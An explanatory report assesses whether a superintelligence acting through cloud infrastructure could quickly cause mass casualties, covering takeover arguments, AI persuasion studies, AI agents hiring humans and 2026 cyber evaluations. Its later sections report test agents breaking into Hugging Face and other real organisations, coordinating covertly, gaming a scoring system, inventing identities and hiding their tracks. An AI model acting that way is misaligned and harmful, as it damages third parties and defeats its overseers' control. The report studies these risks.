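# Whether a superintelligence acting through cloud infrastructure could quickly cause mass casualties

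## What does the claim say, and what would have to be true?

A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one. Some researchers have argued for more than a decade that such a system would be dangerous even without a body or weapons of its own, because computers now run much of the physical world, including power grids, water systems, chemical plants and laboratories, and send workers instructions through their phones. Critics reply that killing people also requires getting materials, running experiments, building machines and persuading other people to help, and that faster thinking speeds up only part of this work.

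The strong form of the claim is that a superintelligence acting only through cloud infrastructure could cause hundreds of deaths or more within hours to weeks of its first openly harmful act, and that physical obstacles would not slow it enough for people to prevent the deaths.

The best-known version of the idea is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a chapter on "cognitive superpowers". He listed six: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A system with intelligence amplification could use it to acquire the other five. None of the six is physical, which is both what makes the argument attractive and what critics challenge. Holden Karnofsky later argued that large numbers of human-level systems would be enough.

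In September 2026 the argument became a public dispute. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and warned of coming systems. Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes him as saying they could "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources", which is close to Bostrom's list. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, according to 24 Chasa's *Изследовател за изкуствения интелект*, which cites Politico. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who also sits on an OpenAI risk council, dismissed the doomsday arguments as "sci-fi" in the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk*. The security experts Hall consulted for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a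 familiar fight* wanted tighter oversight and saw no reason to panic.

Coxon himself conceded that specific scenarios are very difficult to convey. The two camps mostly stated opposing conclusions about the outcome without describing the steps that would lead to it. The policy debate has since moved on without filling this gap. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that by December, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman were proposing limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities.

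### The system and its reach

The definition of superintelligence covers only thinking ability. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses nearly the same definition, which includes no assumptions about the system's goals or what it can access.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives the most useful description of what a superintelligence could act on in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). What he calls powerful AI is a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, with every interface that a person working remotely has. It can order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions. It has no body, but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and in theory it could design new ones for its own use. The computing resources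 that trained it could run millions of copies, each absorbing information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

Amodei then adds a caveat that the response time of the physical world, or of other software, may limit the system. Most of the dispute is about this caveat. A system that thinks 100 times faster than a person gets through a month of planning in about seven hours, but concrete that needs a month to cure still needs a month. Such a step is a physical bottleneck, meaning that matter, machines or people set its duration and faster thinking alone does not shorten it.

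In ordinary business use, "cloud infrastructure" means rented computers. The claim needs a broader definition that covers remotely operated computing and all the services reachable through it, including accounts, payments, industrial control systems and automated laboratories. This definition favors the claim, as it should, because a narrow one would let critics dismiss the claim over wording alone. It still excludes some things, such as a hand-cranked valve, which can't be operated through the cloud unless a person turns it. An actuator is anything that turns a digital instruction into a physical effect, whether a robot arm or an employee who does what an email asks.

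### Wanting to, killing everyone, and helping someone else

People often argue about this claim while really attacking or defending a different one.

Whether an AI would want to hurt anybody is a separate question. Amodei thinks his hypothetical "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, and he treats whether it would choose to as the key question. He rejects both the view that training must produce power-seeking systems and the view that it never could. An AI could also cause harm without being hostile. In Bostrom's thought experiment, a system told to make as many paper clips as possible turns the Earth into paper-clip factories. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue more generally that badly specified objectives, unexpected generalization and unsafe institutional incentives can all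 produce dangerous behaviour without malice.

The strong claim is about what comes after Amodei's "if". A system with murderous goals cannot kill anyone unless it has a working route to an actuator. Whether a system has such goals and whether it could carry them out therefore require separate evidence.

Extinction is a far larger claim. A thousand deaths would be a historic disaster, but about eight billion people are alive. They live far apart and in very different circumstances, and some would adapt. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that anyone arguing that extinction would follow has to explain both the disaster and why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. RAND researchers devoted a 2025 study to extinction. Coxon and Hubinger were also talking about extinction, so someone could think both men wrong and still accept the strong claim about mass casualties.

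In cases of misuse, a person gives the orders. Amodei separates this from autonomy risk by imagining the same country as a country of mercenaries, and Hendrycks and colleagues also separate rogue actors from uncontrolled AI. The distinction matters a great deal for what an attacker can physically do, because a terrorist who consults a chatbot already has hands, a room, a bank account and a motive but lacks know-how, while a superintelligence on its own has the know-how but lacks most of the rest. Tests in which AI helps a malicious novice are therefore good evidence about the know-how, but they show much less about what AI could do without the novice.

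### How many deaths, and how fast

Legislators and companies have already had to put numbers on catastrophe, and the numbers differ by orders of magnitude.

California's Senate Bill 53, a September 2025 law on the largest AI models, sets the lowest threshold. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Three kinds of model conduct count. The first is expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, which is misuse. The second is a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight. The third is evading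 the control of the developer or user. The figure of 50 is a legislative choice with no deeper basis, and an earlier California State Assembly analysis of the bill gave it as more than 100.

OpenAI's own threshold is much higher. Its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The 2023 version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, referred to "many individuals" rather than thousands. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), a separate document for legal compliance, uses California's threshold of more than 50 people but counts only deaths, while the law also counts serious injuries. The higher threshold may change too, since Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported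 in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*.

"Mass-casualty harm" here means deaths or grave injuries from the low hundreds upward, in one event or a linked series, which falls between the two thresholds. Financial loss does not count, although it does in both official definitions. The Los Angeles Times reports that in September 2026 Amodei warned that AI agents acting together might be only months away from being able to seize control of the internet, which could cost billions of dollars. That could cross California's threshold even if nobody died.

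"Quickly" can refer to preparation time or execution time. Preparation time is the time needed to obtain access, materials, helpers and working equipment before any harm occurs. Execution time runs from the first openly harmful act to mass deaths, and "rapid" here means hours to weeks. An attack could be rapid in execution after months of preparation, just as a twenty-minute fireworks display can take months to organise. A superintelligence might finish the paperwork in minutes, but that would not make shipped materials arrive sooner, and a long preparation would give anyone who noticed it time to raise concerns.

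Bostrom's takeover scenario has the same division, with a covert preparation phase followed by an overt one. If people can detect the preparation, they have time to act even if the execution is very fast. Otherwise they may have only hours of warning, which is less time than institutions need to respond. SB 53 gives a developer 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and 15 days for other critical incidents, so in the fastest version of the claim the attack would be over before the first report was due.

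Execution time is also an imperfect measure of danger, because people may lose their last chance to stop a slow harm long before most of the deaths occur. OpenAI tracks a risk most closely only if the harm is immediate or has no feasible remedy once it has begun, and the second condition can cover such slow harms.

### The five steps

Any harm of this kind has to pass through five steps:

1. Access. The system reaches a computer, an account or a person from which harm could start.
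2. Control of an actuator. It can make something in the physical world move, open, mix or fire, or get a person to do so.
3. A physical effect. The actuator does what the system intended, and the effect is dangerous.
4. Growth to mass scale. The effect reaches hundreds of people or more.
5. Failure of the human response. Nobody detects, stops or contains it in time.

At a water company, an attacker who can read the staff's email has access, and one who can also move a valve has some control. Whether the water becomes unsafe depends on tanks, dilution and mechanical limits, and whether hundreds of people drink it depends on how soon someone notices and warns them. Taken literally, Coxon's "hack anything" would settle the first step and much of the second, but leave the other three open. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a similar sequence that continues through civilization-scale catastrophe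 and failed recovery to an existential outcome, and they insist that each transition needs its own argument.

The arithmetic of such a chain is simple. If all five steps are necessary, the chance of the whole is

P = p1 × p2 × p3 × p4 × p5

where each p is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier ones did. No factor can exceed 1, so the product cannot exceed the smallest factor, and it falls below it as soon as any other step is uncertain. Take some invented values: 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6. The weakest link is 0.3. The chain as a whole comes to about 0.065.

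Alternative routes raise the total probability again. With three independent routes, each at 0.065, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.065)³, or about 0.18. Real routes are unlikely to be independent. If the same monitoring team guards all three, one lapse or one alert colleague may decide the outcome of them all, so the extra routes would add less than the formula suggests.

The phrase "given that the earlier ones did" also matters, because a system good enough to get through the first step is probably good at the second too. Anyone who multiplies five separately guessed probabilities will therefore tend to get too low a figure. An attacker whose failed attempt went unnoticed can also try again. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against multiplying capability, autonomy, access and the rest in one universal formula, because different factors matter on different pathways. The chain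 is more useful as a checklist for identifying the hardest step on a given route and asking whether blocking it would stop the attacker or just make it switch to another route.

### Where the destructive power comes from

Routes to mass casualties differ most in the source of the destructive power, and three kinds cover the field.

Warheads and stores of toxic chemicals can already cause mass casualties, so a superintelligence that could set them off or release them would not need to run experiments or build a factory. Its preparation might be almost entirely digital, and the attack itself could take only hours. It would still have to get past any safeguards the owners have put between a network and the hazard.

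A system might also act through people by persuading, paying or deceiving them. Amodei points out that people already do many things on behalf of someone they have never met. Human helpers can do the physical work that the system cannot, but they work at human speed and may have doubts, make mistakes or call the police. They can also serve the other routes, for instance when a deceived employee carries out the last step needed to reach an existing hazard.

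The remaining route is to build something new, such as a pathogen, a fleet of robots or a factory. OpenAI's "Critical" level for biology includes the extreme case, in which a model uses tools and equipment to complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human intervention. The company associates that level with possible deaths in the millions. This route has the most physical bottlenecks, and nearly all of them occur during preparation.

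The obstacles to a nuclear attack depend heavily on whether the attacker makes a weapon or launches an existing one. Making one requires fissile material and specialised equipment, which OpenAI lists among the significant physical barriers. An attacker trying to launch an existing weapon needs neither, but has to get past the people and procedures that guard it.

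## How can software without a body act on the physical world?

The simplest objection is that an AI has no hands to turn a valve or carry a crate. The people who own its computers can also switch them off. Most replies start with the fact that people already get a lot done without doing the physical work themselves. A manager working from home can tell a crew to clear a warehouse, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the example of crime bosses who ran their organizations from prison.

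Yudkowsky and Soares list ways an AI could act on the physical world in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, on the companion website to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that an AI could pay people, blackmail them, trick them or ask for their help. It could do anything online that a remote worker or a hacker can do. It could take over robots, or a company might already have put it in charge of some. It might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

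The assistants matter most because they are the most direct route to a weapon on the list. The list does not cover how the AI would find them, what they would think they were doing, or how long the work would take.

Sienicki and Sienicki also treat a robot body as one of several channels, alongside software, organizations and human operators, but they are careful not to conclude too much from this. Researchers have shown that language models can choose software tools and use the results under test conditions, but this does not show that the models could run a power station reliably.

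So software's lack of a body doesn't by itself settle whether it could quickly cause mass casualties. The answer also depends on how many people it could get to act for it, how skilled and willing they would be, and how soon it could get them.

### Three hundred million remote workers

Holden Karnofsky gave the fullest reply in 2022 on his blog, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He thinks superintelligence would be dangerous, but he sets it aside and argues from AI that is merely as capable as people:

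1. Developers build an AI that can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer.
2. Training such a system takes far more computing than running it, so the computers that trained it can then run several hundred million copies for about a year.
3. The copies earn money through research or trading and spend it on hardware for more copies.
4. They find somewhere safe from shutdown. Human allies might rent property and servers for them, or the copies might keep up a pretence of ordinary work on a company's own machines.
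5. From there they build or take control of enough robots and weapons to overpower everyone else.

The number of copies comes from a short calculation. Karnofsky adapted figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumed that training takes 10³⁰ computing operations, while running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. Then

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

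of work, which is the same as 300 million copies working for one year. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population. The answer moves in proportion to the inputs, so if a copy cost ten times as much to run there would be 30 million of them, still many times the size of any army. But 300 million remote workers have no more hands than one does. Everything physical in the argument depends on the allies and the equipment.

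Karnofsky compares disembodied AIs to a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilization using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about those humans, and therefore about the AIs too. The comparison works well for hacking, fraud and finance. It is less helpful for the physical steps, because the people on the other planet would have the same trouble getting anything built on Earth.

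Karnofsky openly states his largest assumption, which is that humans keep designing AI systems that "coordinate with each other to try and overthrow humanity". This covers both motive and teamwork, and the teamwork matters more than it first appears to, because companies and governments would be using many of the copies, some of them to watch the others. If one in a million of the 300 million copies told a human about the plan, there would be 300 informers. But because they are copies of one model, whatever leads one of them to join in may lead nearly all of them to. Karnofsky discusses the method of coordination only in a footnote, where he suggests that they could open email accounts and write to each other.

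The argument is open to a balance-of-power objection unless the AIs coordinate. If many organizations have AI systems that pursue different ends, the well-behaved systems can help contain the others. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable reply to many AI horror stories but not to his own, in which the AIs are all on the same side.

He also considers a world in which people deliberately run very few such systems, which he describes with the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". He thinks it may be no safer, because a single escaped AI could get onto other computers, copy itself and recruit a few people. From outside, the operation might look like a small finance firm renting servers.

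None of this has a timetable, and nearly all of it is preparation. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but he compares the start of open conflict to revolutions, in which people start fighting quite suddenly.

### Planning permission

Timothy Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, couldn't see how the last of Karnofsky's steps would work. Even if an AI had a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers online, it would need a permit to build a large factory almost anywhere in the developed world, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The workers would eventually realize they were building killer robots, and some would tell the government. Building on a remote island would avoid the officials, but the island would need a port and an airport before work on the factory could start, which might take years, and the deliveries would attract attention.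 Small secret workshops could produce plenty of small arms but not the heavy equipment needed for a global war. Lee admits that a superintelligence might think of something he can't.

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, makes a similar case in CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*, published in September 2026. He writes that Bostrom's paper-clip story "confuses intelligence with power". He argues that turning the planet into paper-clip factories would require planning permission, interest groups would go to court, and environmental activists would stand in front of the bulldozers. He cites the growing opposition to data centers as a current example.

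All of these obstacles apply to projects that are big, slow and visible. Permits and protests are a serious problem for anyone who wants to build an army or pave over a continent, but not for someone who wants to poison a reservoir. Killing hundreds of people takes far less equipment than defeating the human race. Nineteen hijackers killed almost 3,000 people on September 11, 2001, without building a factory. But their plan needed people prepared to die for it, and computing power can't directly supply them. Lee's argument is therefore much stronger against Karnofsky's conclusion than against the smaller claim about mass casualties, where the hard part is finding people to carry out the attack.

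Lee also argues that an AI would need people to maintain its hardware. Computers need electricity, cables and spare parts, and few if any robots have the dexterity to repair an overhead power line or replace a failing server. An AI that killed everyone would soon lose its own power supply, so a far-sighted system would have good reason to wait until it has better robots. This dependence on human repair crews offers little protection against an attack that kills a thousand people, since the crews would still come to work, and none against a system that does not care about its own survival.

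A lack of practical knowledge may also limit such a system. In *Rethinking AI*, Sarah Constantin gave up her earlier doubts that the industry would ever build real minds, but she still holds that mastering the physical world requires contact with it. If she is right, a system that had only read about welding would make a beginner's mistakes and would need a person or machine on site to show it what went wrong.

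Sienicki and Sienicki turn the gap between intelligence and power into a list of what a system needs besides brains. They write a system's effective power as

P = F(c, a, r, d, k; η)

where c stands for its cognitive abilities, a for its autonomy, r for its access to resources, d for the authority people have delegated to it, k for its coordination with others and η for its surroundings, including any safeguards. They give F no particular form, so nobody can calculate anything with it. It does show why a test score says little about danger, since a score measures only c.

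The other terms are less fixed than they look. A system without the authority to approve a payment may be able to persuade the person who has it. Operators also tend to widen a useful system's role over time, so its limits at release may no longer apply a year later. Lee would agree with much of this. He thinks we would be in trouble if we put a hostile AI in charge of everything, and he proposes keeping AI away from weapons and key infrastructure.

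### Talking people into things

People are by far the most available means for software to act on the physical world. They are already everywhere, and they can drive, lift, improvise and open locked doors. Many already take instructions from software. One of Lee's readers pointed out that warehouse staff pack whatever the system tells them to, and that drivers follow the route on their phones. Lee liked the examples but could not see how traffic jams and consumer drones could lead to taking over the world.

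The best evidence on how well AI can persuade people who have a choice is from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 text conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with that of people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

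| Human persuaders | Number | Their own effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching (43 returned) | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

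The debaters lost to the AI even though they chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They lost again after coaching, in which they could practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

The AI seems to have won by writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims moved people more, whether or not the claims were true, and participants were very poor at telling when a partner was making things up. Even at human length and speed, the AI would be a formidable recruiter, because it could match a champion debater while holding a million conversations at once.

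Stating an opinion costs participants nothing, so the fourth experiment measured how much money they gave away. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person over the comparison group, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

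Much the same team had already tested other kinds of action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Tappin et al., 2026) reports that AI raised the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. In those experiments, how far an AI shifted people's attitudes did not predict how far it shifted their behavior. An AI's ability to beat world champions at debate may therefore be a poor guide to its ability to get people to act, and the petition and donation results are more relevant.

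### From a pound to a crime

These experiments are a long way from recruiting someone to help kill people. The participants gave away part of a pound that the researchers had just given them, stakes that Hackenburg and colleagues themselves call low. Giving to a children's charity also fits what most people already think is right. A recruiter for a massacre has to persuade someone to break the law despite their conscience and the fear of prison, and none of these experiments tested whether AI can do that.

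The effects also faded. When the researchers went back to participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they could no longer detect any effect on a new decision to give. One conversation might get a signature, but a plot that takes weeks of work needs someone who stays willing to help until it is finished. Repeated conversations might influence people for longer, but these studies did not test that.

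Some evidence suggests that people can become more strongly attached to an AI. When OpenAI switched off the ChatGPT-4o model, so many users demanded it back that some of the company's researchers were surprised. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the model flattered people without aiming to build a following, and they ask what a smarter system could do if it had that aim. The question is fair, but complaining to a company about a withdrawn product is legal, free and fairly common, so the complaints do not show that users would break the law or make sacrifices for an AI.

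Averages may also be the wrong thing to measure, since a recruiter needs only a few unusual people. If one adult in a million (an invented figure) would knowingly help a stranger commit mass murder, there would be several thousand candidates worldwide. A system that can talk to everyone has a better chance of finding them than any human recruiter. But if it asked people at random, it would get about a million refusals for each recruit, and if one in a thousand of those people called the police, there would be a thousand reports. Choosing targets carefully would improve the ratio a great deal, though each approach to the wrong person would still risk exposing the plan.

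### Errands

A superintelligence could avoid the problem of conscience by not telling its helpers that the plan is to kill people. If the plan can be divided into ordinary errands, such as delivering a parcel, which almost anyone will do for money, no single helper has to agree to anything terrible. The evidence from small-stakes cases then becomes more relevant.

AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) can already hire people for physical jobs through RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026. Early offers included $100 to hold up a sign saying that an AI had paid for it, and The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* called the site "probably just a gimmick". Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for paid manual labor tasks* reported more than 11,000 job ads and described an agent that, while helping to run a convention, noticed the beer was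 low and paid a person to bring more. By December, RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* claimed more than 787,000 worker profiles.

The actual trade was much smaller, at least at the start. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded every public listing on February 20 and found 303. Together these offered 12,049 places, the same number the homepage gave for jobs, so the bigger totals may count places rather than listings. Software had posted 99 of the 303, but a person can use the same channel, so this does not prove that an AI was acting alone. The median pay was $25, and only 14 jobs required someone to be at a particular location.

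Tens of thousands of applications showed that plenty of people were willing to work for whoever was posting, but very few of the jobs visibly got done. Workers filled just 0.8% of the places according to the paper, or about 2.4% based on other figures in it.

Workers could see little about who had posted a task or why, which is what matters most for the errand argument. The site labeled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including every one that had come in through software, and workers saw a description of the task but not its purpose. An AI could hide even more by lying about who is asking, and AI agents have already used fake identities in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. Mehta and Deshkumar also tried seven simple screening rules, which caught 51 listings that human reviewers had judged abusive and wrongly flagged one harmless listing. They expect that a more careful poster could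 evade the rules.

AI has also gathered people without paying them. Yudkowsky and Soares cite language models that planned a storytelling event and invited people to it, and another that caused hundreds to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. People came because going to a parade is a normal thing to do, so nobody had to win them over to a cause. The same goes for the strangers in *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026), where a man said that Meta's Muse agent had given out his address on Facebook Marketplace and sent people to his home without his knowledge.

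Helpers who are kept from knowing the purpose of a job can't tell when it is going wrong. Landymore's main story is about an investor whose agent added 72 eggs to his grocery order. Eggs were not on his list, he checked out without noticing them, and the agent could not explain why it had added them. A superintelligence would presumably make fewer mistakes itself, but it would still depend on strangers who turn up late, misread instructions or bring the wrong part, and who have no reason to think it matters. Each extra helper adds delay and is another person who might later remember something odd.

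Some work also can't be disguised as a routine errand. A courier doesn't need to know what is in the box, but a person who handles dangerous pathogens or industrial poisons has usually trained for years to recognize them, and often works under a license and alongside colleagues. Splitting up the task hides its purpose from a courier much more easily than from a specialist, who would have to take part knowingly or believe a very convincing lie.

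## How far into other people's systems have AI agents already got?

An AI that can break into a computer needs nobody's agreement to use it, whereas recruiting helpers takes time and any of them might talk. There is also much better evidence about break-ins than about recruitment, because AI agents got into the systems of at least four real organizations during 2026 while the agents' developers were testing them. None of these agents was a superintelligence, so a superintelligence could get at least as far against similar defenses.

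### A simulated company network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A model has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over entirely, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

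AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the first simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had done so in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts. The second network involves operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical processes such as power grids. The April version of Mythos Preview had got stuck in that network's ordinary IT sections.

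Ten attempts is a small sample. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a true success rate of 45%, their results would still differ by chance by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The second network is better evidence of improvement, since no model had completed it before.

AISI's shorter tests also show rapid improvement. AISI uses them to estimate the longest task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February it had revised that to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend. They solved nearly all of the longest tasks, so AISI can no longer tell where their limit is. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more.

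These are all easy targets, though. AISI starts the model inside the simulated network, so the results do not show whether it could get in from outside. The networks are small, no security staff monitor them, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. For these reasons, AISI does not claim that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

Live defenders could make a large difference. Suppose an attacker succeeds in 3 attempts out of 10 and nobody notices its failures. Five attempts would then give it an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7⁵). Now suppose that half of its failures alert someone who shuts it out for good, which is an invented figure. However long the attacker keeps trying, its chance of ever succeeding is

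0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.46

The tests resemble the first case. A company with a good security team is closer to the second case, and the incidents of summer 2026 give some idea of how such companies fare.

### Seven hundred agents at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its production infrastructure, the live machines that run the service. The company did not know whose system it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents responsible were its own.

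OpenAI was running its models as agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software weakness into a working attack. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but had meant to keep the models off the internet. The agents got onto the internet anyway and looked for help with the test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained the equivalent of administrator access to one cluster of machines. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, which carried out most of the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the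 attack did not require a much larger model.

Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered the public models and datasets on its site. Tampering with these could have spread the damage to their users. The agents had also used four accounts on four other online services, two of them to help with the attack.

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another as well, but they worked together. OpenAI let three outside researchers study how they did this, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up themselves. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

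One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that took them on often passed parts of the work to others. Some risked their own test results by running experiments to get information for the group. Karnofsky had suggested that copies of an AI might coordinate by email. These agents did something similar without being told to, and more than 50 had joined the board within a few hours of the first message.

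By the afternoon of July 11, the vast majority of the agents then using the board had joined the attack. This supports the worry that copies of one model will all join in. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never used the board. Those that found it were usually already looking for a way to cheat, often because their task was impossible, so they were not a random sample.

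The accounts differ on why some 700 agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI and Hugging Face first said that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers by themselves. But the agents suspected that the scoring system would also check how they had got those answers, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built that check.

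### Claude and three real organizations

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases and found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organization (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models were supposed to find a hidden piece of data in a fictional company's network. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online by mistake.

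In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data, which Anthropic considers the most serious impact of the three incidents. In all four runs, the model eventually recognized that the company was real but carried on.

Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview, published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. To publish the package, it needed an account, which required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. It failed to get a phone number or the money to pay for one, but eventually found a way to publish without either.

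In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. It has an obvious interest in that reading, and the facts only partly support it. A model's actions are more excusable if it believes it is in a game, but Opus 4.7 continued after it had stopped believing that. Anthropic also notes that its newest model behaved best, but warns against drawing conclusions from three incidents that weren't designed as a comparison.

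The models used basic methods and found no complex weaknesses, so the breaches are less impressive as hacking. They are also more worrying, because they suggest that a better attacker could enter many organizations.

### Fake identities on GitHub

AISI had its own incident the same month. It had deliberately given agents internet access for a cyber test, so this was not an escape, and it had switched off the filters that normally block misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the test and took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

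That is a far higher rate than Anthropic's six runs in 141,006, but the two figures measure different things. Anthropic searched an archive of tests, most of which may have given Claude no reason to enter other people's systems. AISI's task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond what it was allowed to do. AISI's runs were also not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Neither figure is an estimate of how often an ordinary user's agent would do this.

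In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a publicly used open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. The agent researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, but the maintainer still refused the change. Agents also sent messages and files to other people to try to get them to run malicious code. One recipient was suspicious and opened it in a secure environment built for the purpose.

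Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments showed that AI can out-argue expert persuaders when little is at stake. Here the stakes were higher, the targets were skilled people who were suspicious by professional habit, and the agents failed. AISI investigated and found no resulting real-world harm. It also judged that in several cases the agents failed only narrowly, and because people were vigilant, so a more convincing agent or a more tired maintainer might have changed the result.

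### How long before anyone noticed

The delays ranged from a few days to about four months.

| Incident (2026) | Start | Discovery | Time to discovery | Public disclosure | Time to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face notices the break-in | July 11 | Week of July 13 | 2 to 5 days | July 16 | 5 days |
| OpenAI links the same break-in to its agents | July 11 | July 20 | 9 days | July 21 | 10 days |
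| Claude models enter three organizations | April (earliest) | July 24 | 12 to 16 weeks | July 30 | 13 to 17 weeks |
| AISI's agents target real people | July 25 | July 28 | 3 days | August 4 | 10 days |

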